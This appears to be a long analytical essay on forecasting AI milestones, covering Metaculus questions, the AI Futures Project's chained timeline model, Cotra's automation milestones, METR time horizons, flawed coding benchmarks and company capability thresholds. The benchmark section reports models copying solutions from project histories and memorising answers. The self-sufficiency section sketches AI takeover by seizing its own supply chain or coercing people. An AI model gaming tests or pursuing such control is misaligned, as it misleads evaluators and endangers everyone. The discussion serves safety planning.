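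As of July 2026, the Metaculus question on weak AGI was still open, with a median date of 3 September 2027 from about 1,800 forecasters. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records an earlier median of 18 October 2025. The date therefore slipped by almost two years, during a period when AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who followed only this date would have concluded that AI progress was slowing down.

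The problem arises because the milestone is met only when every test has been passed, and the slowest test may have little to do with what people wanted to measure. Separate forecasts for each test would have shown that three were close to being met and that progress on the fourth had stalled.

A single test can also become obsolete. Metaculus users forecast when an AI would win the actual Loebner silver medal, with a median of July 2031. The question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous", so none of its forecasters received a score.

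### How much depends on wording

In its surveys, AI Impacts asks when a task will be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Zhang and colleagues asked instead when a milestone would be achieved and made public. Feasibility is closer to what a safety planner needs to know, but forecasts of it are much harder to score. An AI system that does a task proves it feasible, but the task may have become feasible up to a year earlier, so the errors in the table may be slightly too small. If no system has done a task, perhaps nobody has tried, so it is easier to prove that a forecast was too late than that it was too early.

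Whether a milestone counts as reached can depend on its exact wording, as it does with StarCraft 2. In 2016 researchers expected AI to beat the best human players at least half the time by 2022, given only a video of the screen. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked players, but it didn't beat the very best players consistently, and it received information from the game in a form other than video.

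The 2016 survey's milestone for mathematical research requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to choose the theorems itself. The Riemann proof doesn't meet that description, even though it is a greater achievement than proving most published theorems.

The wording of a question also affects how its answers should be interpreted. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest match to events. The average answer was 23%. The report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. If every member were certain that 25% of the panel would choose that scenario, the average answer would be 25%, however likely they thought the scenario was. The institute corrected the report after readers objected (*Introducing LEAP*, 2025).

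Some of the tasks AI Impacts added in 2023 should be easier to judge. In one, an AI must download an existing language model and fine-tune it, with no further human input, to improve its score on a benchmark chosen in advance. In another, it must build a website that takes payments, working from a set of specifications. Researchers gave each task at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028. AI agents can very probably do both already, but someone still has to run the tests and record the date.

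## Models that forecast AI through a chain of milestones

Some forecasters calculate each milestone's date from the one before, so when a date moves, readers can see which gap changed and ask why. AI Impacts' surveys, by contrast, don't show how researchers get from their dates for individual tasks to their date for human-level AI. The best-known model that chains milestones comes from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group. It starts with the date when AI takes over programming at a leading AI company and works forward to superintelligence.

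### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates one leading company's progress many times with different settings. These are its main milestones.

| Milestone | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | So much of the programming that the company would sooner lose all its human programmers than its AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Research so good that the company would choose AI alone over the world's best researchers without AI |
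| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually every cognitive task at least as well as the top human experts |
| Superintelligence | Virtually every cognitive task, beating the best people by twice their lead over the median professional |

The group first estimated when the automated coder would arrive by using measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take humans. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons and guessed what horizon an automated coder would need. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power, for AI speeding up its own development, and for each doubling of the horizon being easier than the last.

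In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways of setting the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. They prefer the second and give a simple version of it. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

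The starting figure is uncertain. METR measured speed-ups of only 1.04x to 1.2x in one study, but thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4x in an internal survey.

For each later gap in its 2025 forecasts, the group estimated how long human researchers would take to cross it alone, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. If people would need five years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the gap is six months. The speed-up grew between milestones.

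The newer model puts more weight on *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. An automated coder can set up experiments quickly, but the company still has a limited number of chips to run them on. The wait for a superhuman AI researcher therefore depends on how much the chip shortage slows research, how good AI's taste is when the automated coder arrives, and how fast that taste improves.

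After that, the forecast depends mainly on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes less time than the last. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but new ideas get harder to find. In the 2025 model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the newer model's median case, if only taste improves, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at the first ratio and 13 years at the second. The group isn't confident about this, and doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations. Growth in computing power would also shorten the slow case.

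### The update of November 2026

In August 2026, the median date for an automated coder was November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo also gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

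Their largest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters used a factor of about 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

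Lifland and Halstead must have moved their forecasts for the automated coder much earlier since August. A superhuman AI researcher can also write code, so the automated coder should not arrive after it. Lifland now expects the superhuman AI researcher at least two years before the August forecast for the automated coder. For Halstead, the difference is at least a year.

Kokotajlo has probably changed both his date for an automated coder and the gap he expects between that and a superhuman AI researcher. His two August medians were about 13 months apart. With the same gap, a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 would require an automated coder by about November 2026, the month of the update. If the automated coder date had stayed the same, the gap would shrink to about a month.

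The forecasters also tried several methods that show how much the feedback matters. Extending the recent pace of progress without further acceleration gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. The full model gives a median of February 2027 if the forecasters keep only simulations where AI's contribution reaches 1.7 by November 2026. Those simulations usually start with better research taste and include further speed-ups from automation. TED-AI has roughly even odds of meeting almost the same deadline, which also implies that the next gap is short, probably months.

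The February date deserves less weight than the others because the forecasters think the model may be wrong, and they had not settled on an explanation for the surprising observation. Keeping only simulations that match such an observation is reasonable if the model is sound and one of its unlikely cases has occurred. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast became slower.

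The evidence for the 1.7 figure is also weak. Anthropic redacted most of the information that METR found especially useful. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate of overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution is only about 1.3.

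### The 2025 scenario and what happened

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later stressed that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because AI could arrive decades after that year but only a few years before it.

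Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's early predictions with events and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, full coding automation would come 32 months after publication instead of 21, and the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Giving each prediction equal weight, instead of each category, raises the 65% figure to 75%. By August 2026 the group's estimate of the pace was 70 to 90%. In November the group calculated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario.

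The group's forecasts changed more than these grades did. With Lifland's median settings, the December 2025 model forecast a superhuman coder (an earlier and stricter version of the automated coder) in December 2031, while the original model had forecast one in January 2027. Most of the five-year delay came from correcting the model rather than from new evidence. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The original model had a bug and neglected diminishing returns.

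The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median forecasts for the automated coder earlier, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The November evidence suggested that the corrected model had underestimated early speed-ups from AI, the quantity the correction had reduced. Each correction may still have been right, but the group's forecasts clearly depend on an effect that it has had trouble estimating.

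### Six milestones for automation

In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR proposes a different set of milestones. Cotra warns that changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple the median wait for people who expect it within a few years. Cotra earlier defined full automation as the point at which an AI company could fire its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra admits was arbitrary. The new milestones are based on what would happen to output if people, or machines, stopped working.

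Machines reach *adequacy* in a field when they can make some progress without people, however slowly. Farm machines haven't reached it, because there would be no harvest without people, even though yields would fall by well over 90% without the machines. Machines reach *parity* when removing them would do more damage than removing the people. They reach *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner has nothing to add to a computer.

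Cotra applies each threshold to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. In April 2026, Cotra expected adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, around 2031. Cotra expected production to reach the thresholds later, as AI spread and factories made enough robots. By November, Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded.

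The thresholds are clear in principle but hard to observe. Cotra thinks AI might already have reached adequacy in research without anyone knowing, because no company would hand its research to a barely adequate AI to find out. Parity is easier to investigate, since researchers can ask staff whether losing the AI or losing their human colleagues would hurt more. The AI Futures Project's definition of an automated coder amounts to parity in programming.

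### Self-sufficient AI

In early 2026, Cotra argued in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence for forecasting a *self-sufficient* AI population. Even if every human died, these AI systems could keep their power supply running, build more chips and continue copying themselves indefinitely. This is roughly what adequacy in AI production would allow. Cotra thought such a population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

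Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the target because of the risk that AI might kill everyone. An AI that did so before it could maintain its own power plants and chip factories would also destroy itself. An AI would therefore have to be self-sufficient to outlast humanity, which suggests signs to watch for, such as an AI trying to gain control of what it needs to keep running.

Self-sufficiency isn't a prerequisite for every kind of AI takeover. Cotra points out that AI could control the world while still relying on people for physical work, perhaps by manipulating or coercing them, and says that nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before adopting safety measures. Reaching the milestone depends on what companies build as well as on what AI can do. Cotra regards this as an advantage, because the AI industry has strong reasons to automate itself and would probably lag the technology by no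 more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a longer lag has a substantive disagreement with Cotra about the future, which an argument over the meaning of AGI might have hidden.

### Which transformation comes first

A forecast of AI research gives a planner little information about what else will have changed by then. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* describes three orders in which the types could arrive and what would be worth doing now under each.

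| Path | What happens before highly advanced AI | What becomes more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Very little | Preparing to automate safety research and to coordinate a slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | Rapid growth, job losses and new technologies | Legal rules for AI agents, and protecting the balance of power |
| Epistemics first | AI changes how people find information and make decisions | Making those tools trustworthy, and plans that need large-scale cooperation |

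Someone who expects the first path can leave many other problems until after superintelligence arrives. On the second path, governments might be weaker than they are now, or much more willing to act on AI, so a plan that relies on today's institutions could fail. Forethought also thinks people can partly choose the order. For example, funders could speed up forecasting and coordination tools so they arrive before the most dangerous systems.

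The main counterargument is that superintelligence matters most and may come too soon for anything else to change the world first. Forethought replied that technology rarely advances in large jumps and that existing AI already seemed close to powering other transformations. The November forecasts weaken this reply, because slower institutions would have little time to adapt if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027. They don't weaken the broader argument that the order of these transformations affects what is worth doing, and if anything they make it more urgent to work out which path the world is on.

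### Objections to the chain

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Many people who forecast later dates doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything, because AI may need slow-to-collect data from other fields, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. The AI Futures Project concedes that its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough. Cotra answers that AI research would probably produce systems that learn new skills from far less data, but nobody can test this yet.

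A forecast of transformative AI also needs milestones after TED-AI. Cotra suggested in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but think it will change the physical world very slowly. A better estimate of when AI will automate research would barely help them forecast transformative AI.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. According to a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. That would still leave a factor of about 1.6 to explain, so this objection reduces AI's probable share of the acceleration but doesn't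 eliminate it.

Reports from Anthropic's staff are an even weaker guide. In informal polls, they said AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was 40%, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked about replacing its latest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than working without AI, so its survey understates AI's total effect.

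Mistakes in the first link carry through to every later date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) mainly objects that one setting, for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes, can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project largely accepted this criticism, which was one reason it added the methods based on coding speed and revenue. All three methods gave similar dates in August, which was mildly reassuring but didn't prevent the surprise in November.

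Finally, the gaps depend on the first date and on one another. In the December 2025 simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had later doublings that sped up more than in the original model, compared with 17% of all simulations. If automation works well early, it will probably work well later. Kokotajlo has suggested that a company that reaches the milestone late could also advance extremely fast afterward, because it will have had more years to accumulate chips.

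### A small chain with numbers

A three-link chain shows how much each input matters. The first link is Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimate of May 2028 for an automated coder. For the second, suppose that human researchers would need five years to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher, but AI makes them five times as fast. This link then takes one year and ends in May 2029. For the third, suppose that superintelligence requires six more doublings of research speed, each taking four months. These take two years, so superintelligence arrives in May 2031.

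| Input | Fast and slow values | Date of superintelligence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding speed-up in August 2026 | 4 and 1.2 | September 2030 to May 2032 | 20 months |
| Months for the gain to double | 3.5 and 8 | November 2030 to June 2032 | 19 months |
| Speed-up that marks an automated coder | 10 and 40 | December 2030 to October 2031 | 11 months |
| Research speed-up in the second link | 10 and 2.5 | November 2030 to May 2032 | 18 months |
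| Length of each later doubling, compared with the last | 0.7 and 1.2 times | May 2030 to September 2032 | 28 months |

The last input, the ratio between later doublings, moves the date most, even though it affects only the last link. It is also the hardest to measure now. Better studies of programmers could narrow the first two ranges within months, but this ratio may stay mostly a guess until AI is doing the research. The fuzzy definition of an automated coder matters least here, because doubling the threshold adds only about one doubling of the gain.

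The inputs may also move together. If AI research is easy to automate, the doubling time, the research speed-up and the later ratio could all take their fast values, and superintelligence would arrive in May 2029. If all three are slow, it would arrive in October 2034. That range is about 65 months, compared with roughly 38 if the three varied independently. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that small changes in acceleration can shift dates greatly. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that a plan should work whether the crucial events come that year or later.

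### What the models can show

Like simpler probability calculations, a model of this kind can expose contradictions and show which measurements would be most useful. Deciding in advance how to interpret those measurements makes it harder to explain away a surprise. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote down several such interpretations, including that AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be a reason to expect earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less a reason to expect later ones.

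Running more simulations can't show that the guessed gaps are right, because every simulation uses the same guesses. Agreement between methods is also limited evidence, because several of the November extrapolations relied on Anthropic's data and an error in those data could have affected them all.

The models also produce forecasts that people can check sooner than a date for superintelligence. The group could publish its probabilities for AI's contribution to research speed six and twelve months ahead, and an outside evaluator such as METR could measure the result at several companies. If METR's central estimate is right, the August model forecast this contribution badly, but that is only one result from one company. A few more rounds would show whether the model is improving before anyone has to rely on its superintelligence date.

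## Measuring AI milestones and gaming the measurements

A milestone forecast is useful only if observers can tell when someone has reached the milestone. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public records, but found the records too thin and audited them instead.

Costa wanted to relate AI systems' abilities to the computing power used to train them. Costa's audit covered 62 systems, up to 12 August 2026. It found an estimate of training compute for 43 of them and a METR time horizon for 26, but both for only seven. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no time horizon. Most closed systems had a time horizon but no compute estimate, and no closed system from 2026 had a compute estimate.

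The figure of seven may be slightly too low. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists measurements of several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. These may be missing from Costa's analysis because Costa used only the newer version of METR's test.

METR's time horizon programme also supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73%). These results share tasks, human timings and a statistical method, so one mistake can affect them all. In March 2026, METR corrected one such mistake, an unintended extra term in its curve-fitting (METR, 2026). Costa chose the 62 systems partly to suit the planned forecast, so the percentages don't describe the whole field. A larger sample would still lack the compute figures that companies keep private.

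### Joining an old test to a new one

As AI improves, researchers have to replace tests that have become too easy, so tracking a long trend requires joining the old scores to the new ones. For example, if a school introduces a harder mathematics exam and every pupil gets ten marks fewer, teachers can add ten to the new marks to compare them with the old ones. But if weak pupils lose twenty marks and strong ones lose none, the new exam also widens the gaps between pupils. A chart that joined the two sets of marks would then show pupils improving faster after the change, even if they were learning at the same pace.

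Costa found signs of stretching when METR moved from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1. For the seven systems with scores on both versions, a doubling on the old one corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. That alone would shorten a doubling time of five months to about four. But the data fit anything from almost no stretch to a 2.6-fold increase. Costa calculated that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems scored on both versions.

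The answer can also depend on how an analyst expresses the scores. Six systems in the audit had results on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Costa found almost no stretch when comparing the odds of a correct answer, but a stretch of nearly two when comparing ratios of the percentage scores.

### Time horizons

A time horizon replaces a yes-or-no milestone with a number that can rise gradually. METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

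chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the system has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task. Its chance reaches 99% only for tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

A milestone such as "AI completes 40-hour tasks" therefore needs a stated success rate. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had expected AI to complete 40-hour tasks in about spring 2027. If a 50% success rate is enough, AI reached the milestone a few months earlier than that.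 If the milestone requires 80% and β is 1, AI would need two more doublings, or about seven months.

METR acknowledges that its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are tidier than real jobs. It expects time horizons to vary enormously across other kinds of work. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026).

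METR added longer tasks in November. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates too, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI did worse on the work in the update that requires judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that AI can do a week of research.

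The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human task times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but it could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress at the current pace, but it was more than eight months when horizons doubled every seven months. The same error in the horizons therefore shifts a milestone's date less when AI is improving quickly.

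The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the time humans need, which gives more support for extending the trend in that range.

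### Combined indices

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models, only about a fifth of the possible pairs, but the overlaps let them compare models that had never taken the same test. Chess ratings similarly compare players who have never met. The formula is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

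Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's model had roughly tied with it. An Epoch AI data insight from September put the usual gain at about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress.

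Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture a model's abilities. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The formula probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are, because few models do well on them yet. Many of the scores also came from outside tests in which different models had different tools.

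The index can still be useful for forecasting. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula linking it to time horizons. Combined with the trend they measured in late 2025, the formula implies a 40-hour horizon in about November 2026, which is when METR reported a horizon of one working week. This is only one match, and Ho and colleagues had fitted the formula to METR's earlier data. Points on the index also have no everyday meaning, so people could easily check whether an AI had scored 180 but would struggle to say what it could do.

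### Passing without the ability

Chip makers could reach a new node by changing a label, and Harpy passed DARPA's test with a very narrow grammar. AI benchmarks offer more ways to meet a milestone without the progress it was meant to measure, some of them unintentional. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 500 problems from open-source software projects, each reviewed by three developers. An AI system reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass tests that the system hasn't seen.

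OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI asked engineers to examine 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). One problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention. If those 82 problems could be solved only by luck or memorization, the highest honest score would be about 84%, close to the existing record. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* was labeled "Flawed" but still gave an earlier error estimate of 5 to 10%.

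Models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning drew on the project's release notes. OpenAI also probed models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce fixes or problem descriptions word for word. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the record had gained in six months. (Earlier models may have remembered some of them too, so memory needn't explain the whole gain.)

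Some passes were also undeserved because the fixes were poor. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected many of them. The benchmark was also failing some good solutions.

Developers can also tune a model to a test without showing it the answers. Brand and Denain point out that SWE-bench Verified focuses on simple bug fixes in familiar projects, so a model could become very good at these and remain poor at other software work. Ho and colleagues found that predicting models' time horizons from their SWE-bench Verified scores was less accurate than assuming the average time horizon for every model.

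Scores can also rise without any change to the model. Key models performed significantly better when Epoch AI retested them in February 2026 after upgrading its tools and token limits. A model that had scored just below a milestone could have passed it because of the upgrade alone.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

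The top score seems too high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests check too little, but solving all of these and all the sound tasks would give a score of only 75 to 77%. On other broken tasks, models may have guessed the unstated requirements or copied the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

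### One try or sixteen

Even with sound questions, whether AI has reached a milestone depends on the standard for passing. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues had each model answer every question six times and used the results to calculate its chance of meeting each of several standards.

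| Standard | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one try | 97.8% | 91.2% |
| Right at least once in four tries | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Right on all four tries | 97.5% | 87.8% |
| Right on all four tries at all four variants | 92.4% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98% on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to get all 16 answers right. If the milestone were 90%, 12 of the 18 models would have reached it on one try, but only GPT-6.2 Astra would have reached it when all 16 answers had to be right. Even Astra fell to 74% when Kelly and colleagues had it reason less before answering.

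The strictest standard may require more than human reliability. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on the variants or asked them to repeat their answers. If their mistakes were independent, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time, though they would probably tend to repeat the same mistakes. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on everyday questions.

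The right standard depends on the purpose. A hospital that uses AI to read charts needs it to be right every time. But for dangerous abilities, a standard that strict would be met too late to serve as a warning, and so would a high readiness level.

### What the remedies cost

Developers can't easily train on hidden questions, and Kelly and colleagues withheld 432 of their 544. But outsiders can't check an answer key they can't see, so the test's makers have to do more checking. OpenAI's audit of 138 problems took at least 828 separate reviews by engineers. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the 251 groups of questions that had passed their human test, because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task.

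Independent evaluators have less reason than developers to choose flattering settings, but they are slow and need access. METR takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model and skips some releases. Because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, readers had to trust METR instead of the company. The assessment also didn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's report as showing that it had, while the company said only that it "may imminently" do so.

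Linking successive versions of a test is also slow. At METR's pace, measuring 31 systems one after another would take seven to fourteen months, and some may no longer be available. For example, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash before Kelly and colleagues ran their final tests.

Higher reliability standards require many more trials. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 successes in a row. That is easy to test with questions about coffee mugs but probably impractical with week-long tasks. The answer key also has to be more reliable than the standard. If 5% of its answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 95% and miss a 99% standard.

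Using several measures for each milestone makes it less likely that one flawed test will show the milestone as reached. Costa identifies 16 kinds of measure that could complement one another, including field experiments and measures of reliability. But the measures will sometimes disagree, and if AI must pass all of them, an obsolete test can hold up a milestone, as happened with the Metaculus question about *Montezuma's Revenge*. A forecaster could instead require AI to pass two out of three measures from different organisations, and publish the date it passed each one. Measures that share tasks or data should count as one. The results in Costa's audit came from 16 sources, but METR supplied so many of them that they were no more diverse than results split equally between two sources.

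### Dates drawn from the same tests

Forecasts of calendar dates share these problems, because many of them extend the same measurements. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put progress at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and took this to suggest a median of three years to AGI. Some of that apparent acceleration may have come from the new tasks, since METR found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included.

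Suppose a forecaster expects a major change when AI's time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of work. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach that length in about 20 months. If the revised tasks exaggerate growth by as much as Costa estimated, the doubling time should be 4.3 months and the wait about two years. Readers can redo the calculation if they know the horizon, the version of the test and the success rate, but not if they see only the resulting year.

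## Capability thresholds in safety plans

AI companies already plan around milestones. Under their safety policies, if a model reaches a stated ability, called a *capability threshold*, the company must have stated safeguards in place before it releases the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before it develops the model further. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The rule contains no date, so someone who expects that ability in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2040 can both accept the rule.

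METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy based on it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve companies that had such policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Three rules about automated AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all have a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The table compares the three policies.

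| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
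| Evidence | The pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | Tests that the company's staff choose | "Early warning" tests, and records of how much AI speeds up Google's own research |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight from a board committee | "The appropriate governance function" |
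| What follows | Published risk reports, logging of all critical AI development, alignment tests and security research | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Very strong security, and a written safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

OpenAI has the strictest consequence and the most distant threshold. METR's October 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is roughly where Anthropic drew its line, but a long way short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. (The baselines differ, since OpenAI compares with 2024.)

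*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that a fivefold speed-up sustained for "several months" is far too late a threshold. If "several months" means six, AI would make two and a half years of ordinary progress before the rule applied. The critique also objects that nobody has defined a "generational" improvement, and that OpenAI had outside evaluators test GPT-5.5's biological and hacking abilities but not its ability to improve AI. It proposes that OpenAI stop when METR's time horizon reaches two months, about the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference.

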